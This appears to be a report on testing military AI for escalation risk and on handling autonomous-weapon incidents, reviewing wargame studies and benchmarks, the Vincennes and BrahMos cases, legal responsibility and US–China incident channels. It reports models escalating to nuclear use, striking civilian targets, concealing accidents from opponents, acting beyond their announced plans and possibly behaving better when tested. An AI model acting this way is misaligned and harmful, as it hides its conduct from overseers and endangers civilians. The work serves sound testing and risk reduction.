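A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself that reviewers are approving nominations without checking them, because good software should produce mostly good nominations. Planted errors are a better test. Airport security software already inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A military version could add false nominations to the queue, provided a separate safeguard prevents them from reaching a weapon.

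Tests of reviewers need enough planted errors to estimate the catch rate reliably. If reviewers catch 10 out of 50, the estimated rate is 20 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 34 per cent. The tests should also include correctly identified targets that would be dangerous to strike, such as a radar with a nuclear role, because a team that catches every misidentified lorry might still approve that strike.

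## Testing systems for escalation before they are used

To find out how often the software will recommend something that could widen a war, testers have to run it through hypothetical crises and record what it does. Planted errors can show only how often reviewers miss a bad recommendation.

Part of testing a weapon with fixed rules for escalation is straightforward. Testers feed its sensors simulated attacks of known intensity, in clear conditions and under jamming, and measure whether it responds with more force than the attack used. A language model that advises a minister is harder to test because the effect of its advice depends on the crisis and on who reads it. Researchers have mostly tested these models with wargames and written questions.

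### A wargame with human players

In a wargame that RAND described in 2020, human players controlled autonomous and uncrewed systems. They signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, and the systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals meant to calm a crisis.

A game like this is a good way to find routes to escalation that designers had not considered. An engineer checking the software would probably not predict that a commander might raise a system's autonomy as a gesture. But one game cannot show how often escalation would happen, because another group of players might behave differently. Games also push players towards action in a way that real crises do not, according to *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) by League and Dawson, two analysts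 at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

### The first games between language models

A language model can play hundreds of games in hours. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), one model at a time played eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. The game started in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack, and the nations chose from 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which later reused the game, reports that all five models escalated at first in every scenario and that none de-escalated over the course of a game. The increases were sudden, followed no clear pattern and in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

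GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was the only one of the five models trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. This fits the idea that such training makes models more restrained, but a single model without it is weak evidence.

The scoring can also hide the use of a nuclear weapon. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. A nation that opened peace talks 30 times and then used one nuclear weapon would finish on zero, the same as a nation that had done nothing. Testers therefore need to report the worst act in each game as well as the average score.

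Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a two-move wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the others. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether they were asked to simulate a discussion among the players or only to state the team's decision. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange, and the models could not reproduce the effect of players' backgrounds and preferences. A tester who uses a language model to play the rival should therefore not assume that the rival's officers would act as the model does.

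### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play against one another as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options, adapted from Kahn's ladder, that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities.

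Each model played 14 sides, where a game against itself counts as two. The table gives the share of those sides in which the model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | "Tactical use" or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

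League and Dawson cite Payne as finding tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. Payne's paper gives that figure twice, once for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and once for games with tactical use. Both can be right, since each means 20 games out of 21. The game without tactical use must be the one in which two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond signalling.

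However, the paper's appendix shows that "tactical use" covers every option from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two that only threaten a strategic attack. Payne counts three occasions when a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these were in three different games and no nuclear use followed, weapons were actually used in only 17 of the 21 games, or 81 per cent, which is still very high.

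Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. In games without one, it crossed the tactical threshold 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75 per cent. In one of these, it mostly held back for 18 turns and on the 19th chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes. A tester who stopped after 15 turns would have judged the model restrained. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

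Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew that it was one. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that one had been unintended, although the instructions prompted models to consider doing so. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Both all-out nuclear attacks that the table attributes to GPT-5.2 were accidents. The model had chosen a final warning in one game and the campaign of strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war. The table counts outcomes, whether or not the model chose them, so some of the lower crossings may have been accidents too.

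No model used the eight options for making a concession, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest option they chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, in about 7 per cent of decisions. Payne suggests that training may make conceding harder to learn than escalating, or that the models predicted any concession would ruin their reputation.

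The scoring could explain this more simply. Whichever side chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. A concession therefore almost always lost territory and gained nothing, whereas in a real crisis it might end the danger. Some scenarios also strongly encouraged the use of force. One included a warning of an imminent nuclear attack and the statement that "success requires decisive nuclear action". A model that escalated in response was also following its instructions.

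The games give better evidence on two other points. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear threats and strikes. The models' announcements also did not reliably predict their actions. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but at middle levels it went further than announced in 70 per cent of cases. A tester has to record what a system does, because its stated plan may look much safer than its actions.

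### Asking the same question five times

Payne's games are long, and there are only 21 of them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses short questions, asked many times. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, producing about 380,000 responses. The researchers come from CSIS and Scale AI, which also supplies planning software to the US military.

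In the escalation scenarios, models could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. The share of answers in which a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Almost all of these were threats, and no model chose nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of answers.

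The benchmark's 2 per cent is a rate per answer, while Payne's figure is a rate per game, which explains part of the gap between them. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, which is the benchmark's highest rate, about 45 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the models tested or a game that rewards greater escalation.

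The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, a tester who asks once will miss it 80 per cent of the time. Consistent answers are not necessarily safe, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

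The country being advised affected the models' choices more than changes in wording did. In otherwise identical situations, models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the rate for three of the eight models, by between four and eight percentage points.

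Fixed options can distort answers, so the researchers repeated a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice. Models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers, often to combine options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether 8 per cent is more or less than a panel of diplomats would choose.

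### Does the escalation come from the model or the game?

Elbaum and Panter think the alarm about these results is premature. They replayed the peaceful version of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and tried two easy changes. One was to lower the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The other was to add a few lines to the instructions.

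| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to balance objectives and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8 per cent. The instruction to consider de-escalation eliminated nuclear actions.

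The reductions are large, but each rests on ten games with one model. If none of ten games includes a nuclear action, the true rate could still be as high as 26 per cent of games, at 95 per cent confidence. A low temperature makes a model repeat its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is restrained. Scores still rose over the 14 days in every version. If one staff officer can add an instruction, another can remove or reverse it. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that the game does not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so a model that gave way to every demand would score very well.

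Even without special instructions, models can be very restrained. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models short crisis scenarios over a sea area, a border and a trade route, with a choice to negotiate, match the rival's move or escalate. In more than 700 decisions in English, they escalated once. When the border crisis was in French, they escalated in about 5 per cent of decisions. They were also more likely to match the rival's move when the story described a loss instead of a gain. In the English border crisis, they did so 75 per cent of the time in the loss version and 32 per cent in the gain version.

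Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both of Payne's experiments. It almost never escalated in the short crises, but it reached the tactical threshold 86 per cent of the time in the nuclear games. The same model can therefore look cautious or aggressive depending on the test. The two tests also rewarded escalation differently. In the short crises, escalating had a 75 per cent chance of achieving nothing and was worth no more on average than negotiating, while in the nuclear games, escalating further than the opponent won territory.

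League and Dawson suspect the goals matter most. In their own game, two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, faced a crisis over a disputed border. The AI players avoided war when they set their own aims, although they staged some nuclear demonstrations. They avoided it again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. Other writers blame the training data, which they say contains far more about deterrence and coercion than about backing down.

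League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let players describe their moves freely, whereas Payne gave players a menu, so League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered. To find out, they propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately. If escalation followed the goals whether players described their moves freely or chose from a menu, the results of earlier studies would reflect the design of their games at least as much as the models.

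Goals can't explain all of the escalation, because models that received identical questions in the benchmark still differed by a factor of nearly three. Even if they explained most of it, that would be only partly reassuring. Governments in a crisis always have aims, and an official asking for advice will probably state them. A test without goals could therefore pass a system that becomes dangerous when someone tells it to win.

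A tester can find out which facts make a model more likely to recommend war by varying several of them systematically. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, wrote five scenarios, each with seven facts that could take one of two values, making 640 versions. GPT-4o mini rated each version 100 times on a scale from 0 (definitely not invade) to 100 (definitely invade). The average score was about 35. Strong domestic support raised the score by about 26 points and a good chance of victory by about 23. International condemnation lowered it by nearly 10, and heavy civilian deaths had the smallest effect of the negative consequences tested. A ministry could learn from such a result, but not from the average alone, that its software may recommend war more readily after a good opinion poll.

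### Strikes on civilians

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted Rivera and colleagues' game to measure legal and moral risk. Drinkall ran 30 games with each of three models, and in each game six nations fought an air war over 14 turns. Gemini 2.5 attacked a purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in about 17 per cent of its games, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama 3.1 in two thirds. Expected deaths per strike on wholly or partly civilian sites rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

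The casualty figures are averages from a few past incidents, so they are useful only for comparing models. Half of the 30 available actions were strikes, which Drinkall accepts may have encouraged aggression. If every nation used all three of its actions each turn, a game contained 252 actions, and Llama's average of 3.47 civilian strikes was about one action in 73. None of this excuses a recommendation to bomb a hospital, but short tests can miss choices this rare.

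A model could also get a perfect score on this test and still start a nuclear war, because the test does not penalise strikes on military targets, even a command bunker. Testers therefore need to measure unlawful harm and escalation separately.

### What 300 clean runs can show

If a model never recommends a nuclear threat or strike in 300 independent test runs, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent, by the same 3 ÷ *n* rule that applies to limited strikes. The rate could still be just under 1 per cent, and whether that is acceptable depends on how often officials will consult the system. The table assumes 50 consultations in a crisis.

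| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of at least one nuclear recommendation in 50 consultations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.5% |

A dangerous system can also pass a test by luck. A system that recommends a nuclear option once in every 200 runs on average has a 22 per cent chance of never doing so in a 300-run test.

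These figures hold only if the runs are independent and resemble the crises in which officials will use the system. Asking one question 300 times tests only that question. Asking 60 questions five times each is better, but answers to the same question tend to agree. If their correlation is 0.65, close to the typical level of agreement that Jensen and colleagues measured on escalation, the 300 runs provide only as much information as about 83 independent ones, and the highest plausible rate rises to about 3.5 per cent. Asking 300 different questions would be better, though writing them takes far more work than repeating the same ones.

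More runs cannot correct a bias in the test itself. If every scenario rewards force, 30,000 runs will measure very precisely how the model behaves under that condition, but will not show how it behaves when force is not rewarded.

### A test protocol

A tester judging a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon could proceed as follows.

1. **Fix the version.** Test the whole system that people will use, including its instructions, documents, tools and temperature setting, and repeat the tests after any change. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already replaced the models that Payne tested, and results for an old version may not hold for its successor.
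2. **Define failure first.** For the patrol drone in the disputed strait, one failure would be a shot at a crewed vessel without the fleet commander's approval. For an adviser, it might be recommending a strike near nuclear forces without warning of the risk. Record threats, actual use and accidents separately.
3. **Write varied scenarios, and keep some secret from the supplier.** Some should call for force, or a system that never does anything will pass. Avoid copying famous crises. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened in the game, which suggests it was reciting history.
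4. **Change one condition at a time.** Vary the goal, the deadline, the country, the language, and whether the side is winning or losing. Shuffle any fixed options, and let the system propose its own.
5. **Choose the number of runs from the rate that matters.** If officials can accept no more than one failure in 1,000 decisions, the test needs about 3,000 independent runs without a failure.
6. **Run long crises against difficult opponents.** These should include a copy of the system, other systems, and people who are trying to provoke it. Add false alarms, jamming and accidents, and check whether the system reports an accident to its supervisor.
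7. **Test it with its users.** Give officers the same crises with and without the system, because automation bias may turn a poor recommendation into a decision. The officers' unaided answers also provide the human comparison that the benchmark lacks.
8. **Let someone other than the supplier judge the result.** The politicians who set the system's thresholds should also set the pass mark, before anyone sees the scores.

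Most of this testing can take place in simulation for the drone, followed by trials at sea with its weapons disabled. An advisory system needs more of the later steps because it can do harm only through the people who read its advice.

Passing an escalation test would be good evidence that a system rarely fails in crises like those in the test. It would not prove that the system is safe in a crisis the test left out, and real crises are often new in some important way. Testers cannot check their scenarios against a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed rivals, because there has never been one. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. Officers who know that nobody will die may question its advice more calmly than they would in a real crisis.

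A test of one side's system also cannot show how the other side will interpret its actions, so a patrol drone that passed every trial could still help start a war even if it never fired.

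## Handling an incident and deciding who answers for it

Suppose the patrol drone in the disputed strait passes every test and then sinks a coastguard vessel that nobody had cleared it to attack. The rival government has to decide whether this is an accident or the start of a war. The drone's owner has to prevent another attack and persuade the rival that nobody ordered the first one. Persuading the rival is difficult because a government that had ordered the attack might also call it an accident.

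### Making an accident believable

A government might attack deliberately, to test a rival's defences or destroy something valuable, and then claim it was an accident to avoid retaliation. Autonomy makes this lie easier because outsiders cannot question the software. The temptation is greatest when a single attack would achieve everything the attacker wants.

The rival should therefore look for acts that a lying government would be reluctant to take. Suppose it thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If 95 per cent of honest governments and 80 per cent of lying ones would say "accident", that statement raises the probability of an accident only to 54 per cent. Suppose also that 80 per cent of honest governments would ground every drone of that type, but only 20 per cent of liars would, because they may need the drones for the next attack. Grounding the fleet then raises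 the probability to 83 per cent. If half of honest governments and 5 per cent of liars would then open their logs to inspectors, opening them raises the probability to 98 per cent. Refusing lowers it from 83 to 71 per cent.

These percentages are invented, and the calculation treats the three acts as independent. But it shows why an apology alone achieves so little, and why an honest government loses credibility by protecting its military secrets.

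### Stopping the fleet and saving the logs

The owner should first stop every system that runs the same software, since the error could recur. If a fault makes each drone attack wrongly once in 500 days, a fleet of 20 has about a 4 per cent chance of another wrongful attack on any day and 24 per cent over a week. A second sinking after an apology would be very hard to explain. The order should cover attacks but not the interception of incoming missiles, unless the fault affects interception. Grounding the drones is also persuasive because the rival can watch them return to port.

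Next, technicians should copy the sensor recordings, software version, orders and radio traffic before anyone restarts or updates the drone. If the owner does not want to hand these over at once, it can send the rival or a neutral state a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the files that would no longer match if anyone altered them. Inspectors who later see the logs can then check that nobody has edited them since the hash was made. A hash does not prove that the logs were genuine to begin with, so it is more convincing if the owner sends it within minutes of the incident, when there has been little time to falsify them.

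Recordings matter because honest witnesses can be wrong, as the crew of the *Vincennes* were when they reported that Iran Air Flight 655 was descending. The ship shot down the Airbus in 1988, about seven minutes after it left Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The ship's tapes showed the plane at about 12,000 feet and 380 knots, sending a civilian identification code. Crew members reported that it was accelerating and sending a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Investigators thought that the operator who reported the military code had left his equipment pointed at the airport, which military aircraft also used, and had picked up another plane's signal.

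The large screens in the ship's combat centre did not show altitude, so the crew had to compare successive numbers on a smaller display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The Navy's inquiry concluded that crew members had probably distorted the data unconsciously to fit the attack they expected. Later analysts suggested that the captain may have asked about the wrong plane, because the system had changed the airliner's track number and reused the old one for a different aircraft. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, judged the airliner no threat. Without the tapes, the Navy would have had to rely mainly on the crew's mistaken account.

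### What to tell the other side

The first message should go out within minutes and include only what the sender knows: "One of our drones fired at 14.05. We have found no order for the attack. We have grounded all drones of this type and will call again in an hour." It should not guess at the cause. On the day of the *Vincennes* shooting, Admiral William Crowe, the top US military officer, told reporters that the airliner had been outside the commercial air corridor and descending towards the ship. Both claims were wrong. American officials did not publicly acknowledge until 1992 that the *Vincennes* had been in Iranian waters. Each correction gave Iranians another reason to suspect a cover-up, even though the shooting was probably a mistake.

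Staying silent about an accident is also dangerous. In Payne's simulated crises, no model disclosed an accident to its opponent. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a missile, widely identified as a BrahMos cruise missile, into Pakistan. It flew 124 kilometres through Pakistani airspace in under four minutes and crashed near Mian Channu, carrying no live warhead and killing nobody. India did not explain the launch until 11 March, a day after Pakistan's army announced the crash. The two armies have a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India had not immediately told it of the launch.

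Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. Bloomberg reported that its forces had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because something about the launch looked wrong. A single missile without a warhead is an unlikely opening attack, as Petrov judged five missiles to be. The two countries were also not in a crisis. During the fighting in May 2025, India fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases, and an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the armed forces had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming one was nuclear. An accidental launch that week would have looked like another attack, and no message explaining the mistake could have arrived in time.

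The 2022 missile was not an autonomous weapon, and Pakistan's restraint is weak evidence of how a government would react to a drone that had killed 90 people. But India's delay was avoidable, and it left Pakistan to interpret the launch alone for two days.

### Investigating, compensating and correcting

Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, and India refused. India first blamed the launch on a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. In August 2022, after an internal inquiry, it dismissed three air force officers for not following standard procedures. The Air Force later told a court in Delhi that the crew had left the missiles' combat connectors plugged in. The later explanation is more specific, and more believable because it embarrassed the Air Force, but Pakistan could not check it.

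A joint inquiry would have been more convincing, though few states will show a rival how their missiles work. As a compromise, specialists from a neutral country could examine the logs and report only whether anyone ordered the attack, what the system detected and which safeguard failed. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, carried out its own investigation of Flight 655. Inspectors should also be able to question the people involved, since a government could give an unlawful order by telephone and leave no trace in the drone.

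The United States offered compensation for Flight 655 within days, but Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two countries settled in February 1996. Without accepting legal liability, the United States expressed deep regret and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each other victim.

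Prompt payment helps the families but is weak evidence that an attack was an accident, because a state that gained a lot from a deliberate attack could easily afford to pay. A government should therefore pay without waiting for agreement about blame, and it can keep arguing about the law afterward, as the United States tried to do.

The final step is to correct the fault, repeat the escalation tests and tell the rival what has changed. If the drone mistook a mast for a missile tube, its owner could announce that no drone will fire near crewed ships until it has passed a new trial. The rival can watch at sea for breaches of that restriction, but it can't check a promise that engineers have improved the software. The rival also draws conclusions from how a state treats the people involved. The US Navy disciplined nobody for the loss of Flight 655, and in 1990 the captain of the *Vincennes*,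 Will Rogers, received the Legion of Merit for his service in command. Many Iranians took the medal as a reward for shooting down the plane.

### Who can be held responsible

Under the law of state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches its international obligations. The conduct of a navy's drone is straightforward to attribute to the state. A state answers for its armed forces even when they exceed their orders, so lack of authorisation is no defence. A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct and make full reparation.

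Proving that the state broke an obligation can be harder. Some lawyers think the UN Charter's ban on force covers only deliberate uses, so a stray missile would violate a neighbour's sovereignty but not the ban. A state could also plead force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made compliance impossible. That plea fails if the state caused the situation or accepted the risk, and a state whose navy sends out armed software has usually done one or the other. Enforcement is a bigger problem, because the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. State responsibility is still the most dependable route, because it doesn't require identifying which person was at fault.

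Commanders are criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. This doctrine is hard to apply to machines because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one. A commander who releases a drone knowing that it will kill civilians unlawfully can be directly guilty, as with any other weapon. Most war crimes require more than carelessness, but military discipline can cover lesser faults. A navy can punish an officer for ignoring test results or sending a drone outside its approved area. But the navy is then judging its own officer, and may prefer not to find that its system was unsafe.

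An operator who approves a wrong target in good faith has usually committed no war crime. Negligence or disobedience can still justify discipline if the operator had the time and information to do better. Operators risk becoming what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the people nearest to an automated system who absorb blame for failures they barely controlled. One of the dismissed Indian officers argued in court that he had been trained only in maintenance, not operations. If that is true, whoever assigned him shares the blame.

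Victims might sue the company that built the system for a defective design or for hiding a known fault. Such suits have little chance in the United States. Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued both the government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims because American law bars suits over the military's combat activities in wartime, and it extended that protection to the manufacturers. Outside combat, a contractor can escape liability if the government approved precise specifications and the contractor followed them and disclosed the dangers it knew about.

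Having the state pay compensation instead of the developer is partly fair, because the armed forces decide where to use the weapon. But it gives developers less reason to look for faults. A defence ministry can restore some of that incentive by contract, for example by requiring a company that conceals a failed test to reimburse the state for the compensation.

Each route can fail for a different reason, so even where no philosophical responsibility gap exists, every individual may escape punishment.

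### The defence of honest mistake

International lawyers disagree about how far an honest mistake excuses a wrongful attack. The defence is strong for individuals. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact excuses defendants if it means they lacked the intent or knowledge the crime requires. An officer who sincerely mistook an airliner for a fighter did not intend to kill civilians, even if a more careful officer would have noticed that the plane was climbing. More generally, the laws of war judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

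Whether a state can rely on the same excuse is less clear. The United States defended the *Vincennes* shooting as a response to what the crew took for an attack. But in the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), which concerned other American attacks on Iran in the 1980s, the International Court of Justice held that the necessity test for self-defence is "strict and objective". On one reading, a state that was not under attack cannot claim self-defence, even if it sincerely believed it was. Defenders of the excuse reply that governments cannot wait for certainty while a missile approaches. Critics answer that the people on the airliner had done nothing wrong, so the state that made the mistake should be responsible for the harm.

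In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights judged soldiers' decision to shoot separately from the way their operation was run. British soldiers in Gibraltar had shot three members of the IRA, wrongly believing that the three were about to detonate a bomb. The court accepted that the soldiers' belief was honest, but narrowly found that Britain had violated the right to life in how it planned and controlled the operation.

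That division suits autonomous weapons. Software has no beliefs, so only a person can make an honest mistake, often about what the software would do. Suppose tests show that a drone misidentifies one harmless ship in 10,000, and the navy sends its drones past 50,000 ships a year. Each wrongful attack will surprise the officer on duty, but the navy should have expected about five a year. Its leaders can plead honest mistake only if they had good reason to think other safeguards would catch those errors.

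### An agreement on autonomous incidents

The best precedent for handling incidents between rivals is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after years of dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. It required ships to keep clear of the other side's formations and use agreed signals, and it banned them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. The navies exchanged information about collisions through their attachés, and officers met every year to discuss what had gone wrong. The agreement did not limit either side's weapons or set a fixed distance between ships, which made it easier to accept.

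In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on this model. It would focus on ships and aircraft, and aim to reduce doubt about how far people intended a machine's behaviour. Such an agreement could require each side to report a suspected malfunction within 30 minutes, forbid drones from simulating attacks, and have officers compare log extracts at a yearly meeting.

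Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* classes measures that make AI-powered military crises less likely as "governance" and measures that limit their consequences as "preparedness". An incidents agreement would do both. Regular meetings would discourage governments from lying, though not prevent it, because a government that blames software for the same "malfunction" every year will soon lose credibility. The 1972 agreement also relied on captains being able to explain their decisions. If the incident involved a drone, the officers at the meeting would need engineers to help explain what it did.

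In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing forum that draws on another precedent, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement between the United States and China. They conclude that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something practical. This conclusion favours an agreement limited to drones at sea over one that covers every use of military AI.

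### The US–China channel

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident.

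Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but there is no public sign that the channel is operating. On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) still described it as something the coming talks in Shenzhen would create. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what should follow an alert.

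It is also unclear whether China and the US would use this channel to discuss a military accident. China's foreign ministry said in September that the two countries would sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The governments should decide in advance which channel to use, or each may wait for a call on a different one.

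A definition of an incident that covers only weapons firing by themselves would leave out a near miss from earlier in 2026. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a large language model to produce an intelligence report. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. If Americans had boarded it, China would have seen a deliberate act rather than a machine malfunction, and the US would have had to explain that people had acted on a false report.

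The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, are one possible model. They exchange short, standard messages around the clock. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) thinks standard messages could push governments to settle technical and organisational questions. He warns, however, that the centres were built for states reporting their own actions, whereas private companies develop the most advanced AI. That objection matters less for a navy's drone, because the state operates it, though the navy may still need its supplier to explain the fault.

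Getting an answer in a crisis has been a persistent problem between Washington and Beijing. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (logogram) reports that the existing defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, and that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and a mid-air collision near Hainan in 2001. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon. In *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026), Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that Chinese officials will not talk until the top leadership has agreed on a response, "which may take days if not longer".

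Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a dedicated military hotline on which one government could tell another that an AI system's act was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Freeman's point suggests a change to this design, because a government that had to reply with a position might not answer for days. The two governments could instead agree beforehand that a duty officer may always receive such a message, confirm its arrival and pass it to commanders in the area, without waiting for permission or accepting that the message is true.

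## Agreeing limits between rival states

A hotline can help two governments manage an accident, but it doesn't stop either from fielding more autonomous systems that might cause another. To make accidents rarer, rivals would have to agree on what these systems may not do without human involvement. Each would also need a reason to keep the agreement when breaking it seemed advantageous.

### Why one side's restraint may not last

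Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to delegate, meaning to let machines return fire without human approval. A state that delegates reacts faster than one that doesn't. Points stand for whatever each government values. If neither state delegates, each gets 3 points. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both do, their advantages cancel out and each gets 2. The table lists A's points first.

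| | B restrains itself | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by restraining itself. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by restraining itself. A therefore does better by delegating whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both delegate and get 2, although both would have preferred the 3 from mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that holds back on principle while its rival delegates gets 1, and its next government may well drop the policy.

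The first table leaves out accidents. A machine that starts a war by mistake harms both states, whichever one owns it, so the next table subtracts 1.5 from each state's payoff whenever either state delegates.

| | B restrains itself | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| A delegates | 2.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If B restrains itself, A now does better by restraining itself too, because it gets 3 instead of 2.5. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, but so is mutual delegation, because a state that restrains itself alone gets −0.5 instead of 0.5. The race has become a coordination problem, in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

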